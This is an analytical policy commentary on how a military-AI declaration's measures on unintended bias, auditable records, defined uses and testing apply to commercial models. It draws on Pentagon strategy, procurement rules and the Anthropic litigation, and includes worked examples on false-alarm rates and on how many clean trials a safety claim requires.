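Under Measure D, states should take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias" in military AI, meaning systematic rather than random error in a system's results. Training prepares analysts only for errors that somebody has already found, and errors that mainly affect one region or group of people are especially hard to find because a good average score can hide them. Under Measure F, a state's defense personnel should be able to audit development methods and records. The records are often the best way to trace bias to its cause.

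### From the Board's wording to measure D

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board proposed that the Pentagon avoid unintended bias that "would inadvertently cause harm to persons". The Pentagon adopted the equitable principle four months later, but changed "avoid" to "minimize" and dropped the reference to harm.

| Text | Action | Bias covered |
|---|---|---|
| Board's proposal, 2019 | "deliberate steps to avoid" | Unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people |
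| Equitable principle, 2020 | "deliberate steps to minimize" | Any unintended bias in AI |
| NATO principles, 2021 | "Proactive steps" to "minimise" | Any unintended bias in AI applications and data sets |
| February 2023 version | "deliberate steps" to "minimize" | Any unintended bias in military AI |
| Measure D, November 2023 | "proactive steps to minimize" | Any unintended bias in military AI |

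The Defense Innovation Board expected its principle to matter more outside combat than in it, because the Pentagon already intends to harm its adversaries when the law allows. The Board's main example was promotion software that learns from biased personnel records. It also cited an experimental recruiting model that Amazon abandoned because it favored men. The bias apparently arose because most of the applications in the training data came from men. The Board discussed fairness but kept the word out of the principle, since the Pentagon wants a large, unfair advantage in combat and hopes this will deter enemies from starting a fight.

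The equitable principle covers more biases because it omits the reference to harm. A maintenance program might underestimate wear on one type of engine because its data include few records of that engine. Even if the error only grounded some aircraft and hurt nobody, it would still be unintended bias. The drawback is that officials can't tell from the equitable principle or measure D which biases to worry about most, as they could from the Board's wording.

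The Board also wanted service members to be able to dispute a program's evaluation of them. The declaration has no similar provision, so an officer passed over because of a biased model has to rely on whatever appeals her own country offers.

The February 2023 version used the Pentagon's "deliberate", so the drafters switched to NATO's "proactive" before November. "Proactive" more clearly means acting before a bias causes trouble, for example by checking the training data before engineers build the model. But the drafters did not copy NATO's mention of data sets.

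### Why "unintended" and "minimize"

Some bias is deliberate. Steene and Jenks give the example of a promotion model that favors air defense officers, or people with language skills, because the service needs more of them. The Defense Innovation Board wanted systems used in combat to be biased toward finding enemy combatants and away from harming civilians. A measure against all bias would have prohibited both.

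The word "minimize" reflects the limits of what engineers can achieve. Steene and Jenks call the complete elimination of unintended bias "an unattainable standard". The Board had similarly noted in 2019 that every system has some bias because people choose its data, its measures of success and the situations in which they use it.

The words "unintended" and "bias" both leave gaps in measure D. A government that deliberately programmed its promotion software to reject members of a religious minority would not violate the measure, because it intended the bias. Other law might forbid the practice, including human rights treaties the state has joined.

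An intended bias can also produce an unintended one. If few women serve in air defense, a model designed to favor air defense officers will tend to favor men, which its designers may never have considered. Measure D should cover this unintended bias, since Steene and Jenks include sex and gender in their examples, along with race, color, national origin and religion.

Measure D is less clear about what a state should do with a known bias that it does not want to spend time fixing. It sets no limit on how much bias may remain, so an army might learn that its software makes more mistakes in one province, deploy it there anyway, and argue that it has minimized the bias as far as the war allows.

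### A worked example: screening vehicles

Suppose an army uses software to search drone images for military vehicles. The images show 9,900 civilian vehicles and 100 military ones. The software finds 90 of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilian ones. The army then uses it in a region missing from the training data, where farmers drive unfamiliar trucks and tractors. The software still finds 90 of every 100 military vehicles, but now wrongly flags 4 percent of civilian ones.

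| | Familiar region | Missing region |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles found | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 99 of 9,900 | 396 of 9,900 |
| Total alarms | 189 | 486 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 48% | 19% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 98.9% | 95.9% |

The last two rows show that overall accuracy falls by only three percentage points, while the share of alarms that are correct falls from nearly half to less than a fifth. Accuracy changes little because most vehicles are civilian and the software still classifies most of them correctly. But an analyst mainly sees the alarms, and one who learned in the first region how far to trust them would trust them far too much in the second.

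A test that combined both regions could easily miss the problem. If 95 percent of the civilian vehicles in the test came from the familiar region, the average false-alarm rate would be 1.15 percent, which looks almost as good as 1 percent. The army would have to report the results for each region separately.

The damage also depends on how common military vehicles are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were military and the error rates stayed the same, the bias would lower the share of correct alarms from 91 percent to 71 percent. The same bias therefore misleads analysts most where nearly everyone is a civilian.

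Engineers could make the software more cautious in the new region. Suppose this brought the false alarm rate back to 1 percent, but the software found only 60 of the 100 military vehicles. It would flag 297 fewer civilian vehicles and miss 30 more military ones. Measure D gives no guidance on whether that is a good trade-off. Retraining the software on images from the region might avoid the trade-off, but someone would have to collect and label the images first.

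Because a false alarm does not always lead to an attack, the army could have argued under the Board's 2019 wording that analysts would catch the mistakes before anyone was hurt. The higher error rate is itself a bias to minimize under measure D, even if no one is hurt.

### Research on bias in military AI

Missing training data is only one source of bias. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 SIPRI paper by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, traces bias to society, to how developers process data and build algorithms, and to how people use the finished system. It defines bias as skewed performance that treats people differently without justification, depending on characteristics such as race, gender and class. Measure D is broader, because it would also cover the maintenance program's wrong assessment of an engine.

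Language models can have biases about countries. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios on subjects such as military escalation and alliances. Some models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. All seven showed some bias about particular countries, and they often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom.

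Newer models have replaced all seven, so the results are poor evidence of how today's models behave. But they show that two staffs could get different advice about the same crisis simply because they use different models. They also show that researchers can detect such a bias from a model's answers, without seeing its training data.

Militaries need to run tests like this themselves, on their own tasks. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* identifies the lack of proper evaluation and benchmarking as the core problem in the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI.

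### Bias as ideological "tuning"

In 2026 the Pentagon began to treat bias mainly as a political matter. On 9 January the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that forbids the use of models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". Tuning means adjusting a model's behavior after its initial training. The passage is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and rejects diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and "social ideology". The strategy gave the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity", which were to become a primary criterion for buying AI.

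The strategy followed an executive order of July 2025 that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and politically neutral. Vought (2025), the White House budget director, told agencies how to carry out the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The Pentagon issued its own contracting guidance on 20 October 2026, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

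A political slant in a language model can be a military problem. For example, an intelligence officer needs an accurate summary of a foreign election, whichever party the model's developers prefer. The slant can count as unintended bias under measure D even if the supplier added it on purpose, because the state that bought the model did not intend it.

But the strategy's passage on tuning does not cover most of the biases discussed above. The vehicle software's tendency to mistake tractors for missile launchers came from missing images, not from tuning. The White House rules suggest that suppliers might test for bias with pairs of prompts on political topics, but the vehicle software does not answer prompts, and this method would reveal nothing about false alarms in an unfamiliar region.

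The two approaches could also conflict. An engineer might adjust a promotion model because it underrates women with the same records as men. Under the equitable principle, that is a deliberate step against unintended bias. An official who reads the strategy strictly might call the adjustment ideological tuning, though the engineer could reply that it makes the model more accurate.

"Objectivity" is hard to measure, too. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called the 90-day deadline "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". In 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that "continual emphasis on complete objectivity is misleading" because no AI system is value-neutral.

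The strategy does not repeal the equitable principle. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy does not mention ethical AI use. In October 2026, however, the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* still described the ethical principles as the basis of the Pentagon's approach to responsible AI. The principles could still change, because the strategy orders the chief digital and AI officer to align all existing AI guidance with it.

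### Measure F and the missing word "explainable"

Measure F comes from the traceable principle. The Defense Innovation Board's version called for "technical experts" to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems. The Pentagon changed "technical experts" to "relevant personnel", a group that can include commanders and program managers.

The traceable principle treats auditable methods as one part of the understanding of AI that personnel should have. Measure F keeps the auditable methods but omits the understanding. Steene and Jenks write that the measure is meant to ensure both, but a government that reads only the text could keep thorough records that none of its staff can interpret. The measure also covers only the development of AI, while the traceable principle also covers deployment.

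The Department of Defense's 2023 directive has a closely related rule for weapons. Paragraph 1.2.a.(2)(c) requires a weapon's technology and the data behind it to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by" the personnel concerned. The February 2023 version of the declaration called only for "auditable" methods, while the November text has "transparent to and auditable by". The drafters may have borrowed this wording from the directive and left out "explainable", or they may equally have followed the traceable principle, which never included that term.

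Auditing software is different from explaining its output. An auditor with complete records could establish which images engineers used to train the vehicle software, who labeled them and how the software performed in each test, but might still be unable to say why it flagged a particular tractor. The directive uses the phrase "explainable by", so people must be able to give the explanation, and the software does not have to explain itself.

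The omission makes measure F much easier to satisfy with neural networks, which are hard to explain. A strict rule on explanation might have kept some of the most capable models out of military use. The Defense Innovation Board suggested a compromise in which more dangerous systems would need more explanation or other assurance, and a system that puts nobody's life, well-being or property at risk might need none. The drafters could have adopted that idea for measure F, since they used similar sliding standards elsewhere.

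Measure F requires the records to be open to audit by the endorsing state's "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks confirm that the measure is not meant to require access for anyone outside that state's defense establishment, so it gives parliaments, courts, allies and journalists no right to inspect the records.

Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew which vehicles were missing from the training data could disguise a missile launcher as one of them. But defense officials may be reluctant to expose the failures of a program that their own ministry chose, and measure F does not require the auditors to be independent of that program. Even the contracts can be hard for outsiders to see. The Intercept had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts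 Reveal*.

### What an audit needs

An audit of the vehicle software would start with records of its data. The Defense Innovation Board recommended "datasheets", which describe how and when developers collected their data, whom or what it covers, how they cleaned and labeled it, and which uses it suits. A datasheet that listed the images by region would show the gap before the army deployed the software.

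The design history would show what the engineers decided and why. For instance, they might have set the software to raise an alarm at fairly low confidence because their customer cared most about finding every missile launcher. An auditor who knew this could ask whether the same setting made sense in farmland.

Test logs should contain individual results as well as averages. The auditor would have no reason to suspect a problem if she saw only the average false-alarm rate of 1.15 percent. With the result for each image, she could sort the results by region and find the problem in an afternoon.

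The last item is documentation of the finished model, often a "model card", a short summary of the model's intended uses, test results and known limits. This is the easiest record to read, but it covers only what the developer chose to investigate, so it omits any problems in a region that nobody tested.

Some important evidence appears only after deployment. The Board recommended logs of who used a system and for what purpose, reviews after missions, and regular tests with invented cases to check for bias in systems that keep learning. The traceable principle can cover these because it applies to deployment. Measure F does not clearly cover them, although measure I calls for testing throughout a system's life.

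### When the supplier withholds the training data

The Board assumed that the Pentagon could obtain such records from whoever built a system. That is much harder with commercial frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, because their suppliers usually keep the training data secret.

The Pentagon now uses these models widely. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on its department-wide AI portal in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Department of War's strategy aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to such models.

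Under the White House rules, Vought requires American agencies to ask any supplier of a language model for an acceptable use policy, summary cards, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more if their planned use calls for it.

| Record an auditor needs | What agencies must request | What they can also request |
|---|---|---|
| Data records | A data card, if the supplier makes one | The countries of any training done abroad |
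| Design history | A summary of the training process, if the cards include one | Steps that affect accuracy, built-in instructions, content filters |
| Test logs | Benchmark scores, if the cards include them | Results and methods of the supplier's bias tests |
| Model documentation | A model or system card | Changes made by a reseller |

Neither list includes the training data itself. Under the rules, agencies should also avoid, where practicable, forcing suppliers to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. Vought acknowledges that suppliers rarely produce all three of the model, system and data cards, and that a company reselling another firm's model may know less about it. The Pentagon's October 2026 guidance contains the same warning about resellers, Harper reports, but also provides standard contract language for demanding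 documents.

The White House rules also do not bind agencies when they buy national security systems, a legal category that includes command and control systems and equipment that is integral to weapons. Vought only encourages agencies to apply the rules to those purchases and refers them to other policies, including the directive. An office that buys a chatbot to answer questions about leave therefore has a clearer duty to request a model card than one that buys a targeting assistant.

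The way the Pentagon buys AI creates further obstacles. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes that the flexible type of agreement the Pentagon used may provide less accountability and transparency than an ordinary federal contract. Agencies also often buy AI as a service, so they receive the outputs while the supplier runs the model.

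Even the staff of Maven, the Pentagon's flagship program for analyzing imagery, had trouble deciding which data rights to buy, and they still wanted more training after a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting officers. All five agencies that GAO examined, including the Pentagon, reported a shortage of technical experts, which can limit their ability to use auditable records.

A separate GAO survey asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's responsible AI policy, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, so the survey cannot show how common these gaps are.

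Auditors also have little time, because the Department of War's strategy calls for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. The strategy created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a scholarly comment on the strategy, warns that these waiver powers are growing while the workforce that should oversee them is shrinking.

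On a literal reading, a model with secret training data does not comply with measure F, because its data sources are neither transparent to the state's defense personnel nor auditable by them. The measure lacks the word "appropriate", which softens six of the other measures. In this respect it is stricter than the traceable principle, which requires only an "appropriate understanding", and the directive, which requires "appropriate" technologies and data sources.

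A government could respond that the "military AI capability" is the system its own engineers built around the model, including the instructions, connected databases and filters. It could open these parts to audit and treat the model as a purchased component, like a computer chip. This reading would let endorsing states keep using commercial models, but it would exempt the component most likely to contain an unintended bias. Steene and Jenks do not discuss the problem.

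Testing can make up for some of the missing records. Defense staff could give the model 500 intelligence reports, then repeat them with only the place names changed. If the model calls the same truck convoy hostile more often in one country than in another, they have found a bias without seeing any training data. But they would not know its cause, and the test would not detect biases they had not thought to look for. They also could not rule out that the model had seen similar test questions during training, which would inflate its scores.

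The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon run more of these tests itself and rely less on supplier-led evaluations. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

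The Pentagon could try to demand more in its contracts, but its bargaining power is limited. In February 2026 it blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over restrictions on the use of its models. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) says it was still unclear by October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. If the Pentagon cannot easily change suppliers, it is in a weak position to insist on seeing their data.

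Most endorsing states are in a weaker position. A small country that buys an AI targeting tool from a foreign defense company, which licenses a language model from an American laboratory, is two steps away from the people who know what data the model was trained on. Under measure F, the country's defense staff should still be able to audit the data sources. In practice, it might have to choose between a less capable model with open records and a better one that it can examine only from the outside.

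## Defined uses, and testing within them

A state that can't see how a supplier built a model can still test it, but only if somebody has decided what the model is for. Under Measure H, each military AI capability should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and engineers should design it to fulfill them. Measure I calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" of each capability's safety, security and effectiveness "within" those uses, so a state that defines a use badly will also test the wrong things.

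### Where the wording comes from

Measure H combines parts of two ethical principles. The phrase "explicit, well-defined uses" comes from the reliable principle, and the duty to "design and engineer" AI to fulfill its "intended functions" comes from the governable principle. The word "those" links the two, so the intended functions are the defined uses. The rest of the governable principle became measure J.

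The first sentence of measure I restates the rest of the "reliable" principle and adds the words "appropriate and rigorous". The principle had already changed between the Defense Innovation Board's proposal and the Pentagon's adoption of it.

| Text | What the user defines | What testing covers |
|---|---|---|
| Board's proposal, 2019 | A "domain of use" | Safety, security and robustness |
| Reliable principle, 2020 | "Uses" | Safety, security and effectiveness |
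| NATO principles, 2021 | "Use cases" | Safety, security and robustness |
| Measures H and I, 2023 | "Uses" | Safety, security and effectiveness |

A "domain" suggests conditions as well as a task, such as finding trucks in open desert by day, while a "use" can be the task alone. Robustness is also more demanding than effectiveness. The White House memorandum of June 2026 defines it as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Tests that stay within a defined use would not measure robustness in this sense.

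The second sentence of measure I takes its phrase about "critical safety features" from the directive's rule on retesting changed weapons. In the Department of Defense's 2012 version, the new tests included a regression test, which reruns earlier tests to see whether a change has broken something that used to work. The 2023 version keeps the phrase but replaces the regression test with "best-available DoD means and methods".

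Measure I applies the phrase only to "self-learning or continuously updating" systems. The February 2023 version called for a process to monitor these systems, but the November version gives monitoring only as an example of how a state might check them.

### When is a use well defined?

The declaration does not define "explicit" or "well-defined." Presumably, a use is explicit if somebody has stated it, and well defined if an official can tell which tasks fall outside it. "Decision support for commanders" would be explicit but not well defined, because it covers tasks as different as summarizing the weather and choosing a bombing target.

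| Stated use | Can an official tell what falls outside it? | Test that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff work | No | None in particular |
| Summarize intelligence reports | Partly, since the languages and subjects are open | Compare summaries with reports, but it is unclear which reports |
| Summarize English maintenance reports on transport aircraft, for mechanics who also read the originals | Yes | Count the faults that summaries of such reports leave out |

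Steene and Jenks give two reasons to prefer the last kind of statement. A vaguer definition of use makes a system more likely to have functions or produce outcomes that nobody intended, and it makes the system harder to test.

General-purpose language models fit measure H poorly. Their developers train them to handle almost any task that involves text, so nobody designed and engineered them for a specific use such as maintenance reports. A literal reading of the measure would exclude them from most military work.

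Measure H, like measure F, is more workable when applied to the system that a military builds around the model. Engineers can restrict that system's data to the maintenance database and its users to mechanics, then test the result. This reading is more convincing for measure H than for measure F, because a military can define a use without knowing how the supplier trained the model. But the model keeps its other abilities, so a mechanic could still ask it to draft a target list, and it might comply.

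Uses are harder to define for an open chatbot. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy describes GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, as a way of "democratizing AI experimentation". Users discover what the models are good for after they receive them, whereas measure H calls for uses to be defined first. The strategy also makes future funding depend mainly on how much people use each system and how far it helps their missions, so a program manager has some reason to want the widest possible use.

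This approach has some merit, because nobody can list in advance every task for which a chatbot might be useful, and a clerk who experiments with leave forms is unlikely to hurt anyone. A government could still set a boundary by ruling out some uses. It might let the chatbot draft and summarize unclassified text that the user will check, but bar it from any part in targeting, medical care or promotions. An official could apply that rule, and testers could sample the permitted tasks.

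No measure in the declaration requires personnel to keep an AI system within its defined use. The Pentagon directive has such a rule for weapons, which combatant commanders must use consistently with their design and testing. An officer who used a chatbot meant for leave forms to rank targets would not clearly violate measure H or I. Measure I allows testing to be limited to the defined use, so probably nobody would have checked how well the chatbot ranks targets. The best argument against the officer would rest on the "appropriate care" required by measure E.

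A newer Pentagon instruction on software, which took effect on 8 September 2026, comes closer to measure H. It requires each part of the department to determine the risks of every AI-enabled capability for its specific use, Harper reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). Officials must verify before deployment that the system's performance benchmarks are good enough, and must monitor them continuously afterward. The instruction also treats AI-written code as "unverified input", and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

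### What "any lawful use" changes

The January 2026 strategy requires the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is the part of a supplier's terms that lists what customers may not do with its product. The strategy gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

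Such a clause does not in itself conflict with measure H, because it governs what the supplier may forbid and measure H concerns what the state decides to do. An army could comply with both by buying a model for any lawful use and then ordering its units to use it only for maintenance summaries.

The conflict arises if officials treat "any lawful use" as the definition of the use. The phrase limits conduct but does not describe a task, so testing would have to cover everything from payroll to air defense. Lawful uses can also be unreliable. For example, an analyst could lawfully read captured documents with a translation model that mistranslates one sentence in five.

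Defense One took the clause to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a higher one for autonomy. It also acknowledged that the strategy does not explicitly rescind the older standard, and raised the concern that commanders would interpret the situation differently. The confusion is a real risk, but a contract with a supplier cannot amend the directive, whose rules on design and testing still apply to weapons.

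The more practical loss is information about a model's weaknesses. A supplier has usually tested its model far more than any customer has, and its usage policy may reveal which tasks the model can't yet handle. When the Pentagon removes the restrictions, it needs another way to learn about those weaknesses. An "any lawful use" clause would not prevent the supplier from putting the same warnings in a model card, but the buyer would be free to ignore them.

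### The dispute with Anthropic

The clause led to a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Claude's developer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited certain applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". The terms for Pentagon work were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

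Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also oversees developmental testing under the directive.

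Amodei's objection to autonomous warfare was largely about reliability. Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet dependable enough for the job, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The objection to surveillance was more about the law, which in Anthropic's view was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. Anthropic's position was not purely technical, since it also described the limits as essential to its founding purpose.

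Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defense work.

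Under measure H, the Pentagon has the stronger argument about who defines a use, because the measure gives that task to states. In an earlier ruling, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the court summarized the Pentagon's position, which was that the department "must be the one to decide" which uses of its AI are safe. Anthropic did not really dispute this, since it accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and offered to help it move to another supplier.

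But neither side's contract terms would have satisfied measure H on their own. One side's terms prohibited two uses and left the rest undefined, while the other's allowed "all lawful uses" without defining any. The Pentagon would still have had to write its own definition of each system's uses and test the system against it.

The courts have not decided which uses are safe. The California court called that a public policy question outside the case. It ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and exceeded the statute on supply chain risks. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. In a case under a different statute, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, Huamani reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The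 decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

One argument in the appeal, that AI is hard to predict, bears directly on measures H and I. The two judges who later formed the majority both stressed it at the hearing. Gregory Katsas described the model as "still unpredictable" and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to define and test the uses of every supplier's model, including those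 whose makers accept "any lawful use". That clause makes the Pentagon's own tests more important, because they have to guard against some of the risks that a supplier's restrictions might otherwise have reduced.

### How the directive tests a weapon

The 2023 directive sets out a sequence of tests for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review, "regardless of the acquisition pathway".

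Verification checks whether the drone meets its specification, for example whether it turns back at the edge of its assigned area. Validation checks whether the specification suits the job. A boundary based on satellite navigation may work on the test range but be useless where the enemy jams the signal. This stage also includes repeated cyber tests.

In developmental tests, engineers measure the drone's performance, usually under controlled conditions, and fix what goes wrong. If the drone uses AI, they must show that it meets its design requirements for robustness.

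In operational tests, ordinary troops use the drone under conditions close to combat. The director of operational test and evaluation, who does not report to the program building the weapon, oversees the standards for realism. For major programs, the director also approves the test plans and judges the results.

Under both versions of the directive, weapons must also work against "adaptive adversaries", who react to what they see. In a test, a team playing the enemy might paint a decoy tank, watch a drone attack it, and put out 20 more the next day. The 2023 version adds that the adversary takes "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testers need not imagine an enemy with unlimited means. Its definition of failure mentions jamming, spoofing and decoys, so the drone's attack on the decoy would count as a failure of the weapon.

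Testers must also analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody designed but which arises when a complex system operates in a complex environment. For example, two drones might each mistake the other's movements for a target's and circle until their batteries run out.

After the initial operational test, the directive requires further tests whenever the weapon changes. These tests focus on "operating states", such as transit, search, attack and return. A drone with these four states has 12 possible moves from one to another, and its designers will have allowed only some of them. An update that adds a fifth state, in which the drone circles and waits, creates eight more possible moves. Testers need to know whether the drone can now go straight from waiting to attacking.

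Retraining the drone's image classifier adds no new state, but it can change how often the drone moves from searching to attacking. The 2012 version told testers to look for new states and for changes in the possible moves between them. The 2023 version tells them to look for new states and "other relevant changes", which covers retraining more clearly.

Finally, the service that owns the weapon has to monitor for changes in the design or operating environment that call for more tests.

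Under the directive, all of this was once meant to "ensure" that a weapon would work as intended. Since 2023, it has been meant to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will do so. The newer wording is more realistic about what tests can do, but the directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons.

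### What measure I leaves out

Measure I keeps the idea that testing should continue throughout a system's life, but most of the sequence is missing.

| Part of the sequence | 2023 directive | Measure I |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Realistic operational environments | "Well-defined uses" |
| Enemy action | Adaptive adversaries | Not mentioned |
| Unplanned behavior | Analysis of emergent behavior | Not mentioned |
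| Independent tester | Operational test office, for major programs | Not mentioned |
| After a change | New tests for any change | Checks on safety features, if the system learns or updates continuously |
| New surroundings | Monitoring for changes in the environment | Not mentioned |

The declaration's breadth explains some of these gaps, since payroll software does not face an adaptive adversary as a drone does. A government could also argue that "rigorous" tests of "security" naturally include enemy action. Steene and Jenks's principle that effort should grow with the stakes also supports including enemy action in tests of weapons.

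The Declaration's broad scope doesn't explain well why it omits realistic conditions, though. Payroll software also needs a realistic test, with misspelled names, missing records and soldiers who changed units mid-month. The drafters could have added "under realistic conditions of use" without excluding any kind of military AI.

The omission matters because each state defines the use itself. A state could define a drone's use as finding armored vehicles by day in clear weather, test it carefully in those conditions, and comply with measure I. If its army then sends the drone into smoke and jamming, the test results are still accurate, but they come from different conditions. If the definition is very broad, no ministry can afford to test more than a small part of what it covers.

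The treatment of changes is also weaker. Measure I's second sentence clearly covers a drone that learns in flight, but it is less certain to cover one that receives new software every spring, which is hardly "continuously updating". The second drone may be covered only by the general call for testing across the life cycle, which does not specify when a new test is due. A chatbot whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few weeks falls between these two cases.

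The measure also doesn't explain which safety features are "critical". For the drone, they would probably include the limit on its operating area, the command that stops an attack and the check against a list of protected sites. A state has to list its critical features before deployment and record how well each one works at that point, because without a baseline nobody can show later that a feature has degraded.

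### How many clean trials are enough?

Simple statistics show how much testing a strong safety claim requires. Suppose a trial fails if the drone selects a civilian vehicle, and that trials are independent, each with the same probability of failure, p. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

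(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Any higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So np is about 3, and the bound is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the drone fails less than once in 1,000 trials. At ten flights a day, that takes 300 days. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials.

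Even a drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of passing a test that requires 3,000 trials without a failure. A ministry that wants a reasonable chance of approving such a drone has to pay for a longer test that allows a few failures.

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be less reassuring than it sounds. If 200 drones each assess 50 civilian vehicles a day, they make about ten mistakes in 10,000 daily assessments.

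Testers can run thousands of trials cheaply in simulation, and the 2023 directive encourages its use for retesting software. But simulated trials are evidence only to the extent that the simulator resembles the battlefield, and testers can establish that resemblance only with real flights.

The assumption of independent trials is easy to violate. If testers build 60 scenes and fly each one 50 times, they have 3,000 flights. But if the drone nearly always reacts the same way to the same scene, they learn little more than they would from 60 trials, and the bound is closer to 5 percent than to 0.1 percent.

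The calculation doesn't hold against an adaptive adversary, because the bound describes only how often the drone fails in conditions like those of the test. An enemy who discovers a paint pattern that makes ambulances look like armored vehicles can put it wherever it will do the most damage, and 3,000 flights without that pattern provide no evidence about its effect. More ordinary trials therefore can't replace the adversary testing that the directive requires.

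### After an update or a move

The 3,000 clean trials directly tested only the version of the software used in them. Engineers can reasonably apply most of that evidence to a new version if they have only corrected the battery display, but not if they have retrained the image classifier, because retraining can change its response to any image. If there is time for 100 flights with the new classifier and all are clean, those flights alone support a bound of about 3 percent, 30 times as high as before.

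Rerunning the classifier on recorded images from the earlier flights quickly shows whether the new version misclassifies any of them. But it can't show how the drone behaves when a different decision takes it along a different path, where the camera sees things that nobody recorded.

New terrain weakens the evidence even if the software stays the same. If only 30 of the 3,000 flights took place over farmland, the bound for farmland is 9.5 percent, regardless of the overall figure. An army that moves the drone from the desert to a farming region needs new trials there, in addition to any new legal review.

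Frequent updates multiply the work, and the January 2026 strategy allows only 30 days to deploy each new commercial model. A computer can quickly run 3,000 trials of a text task, but somebody or something has to grade the answers. If a person takes two minutes to check whether a maintenance summary has left out a fault, 3,000 summaries take 100 hours. At that rate, grading ten defined uses would take 1,000 hours for every new model. The Pentagon could do that for its more important systems, but a small defense ministry probably could not.

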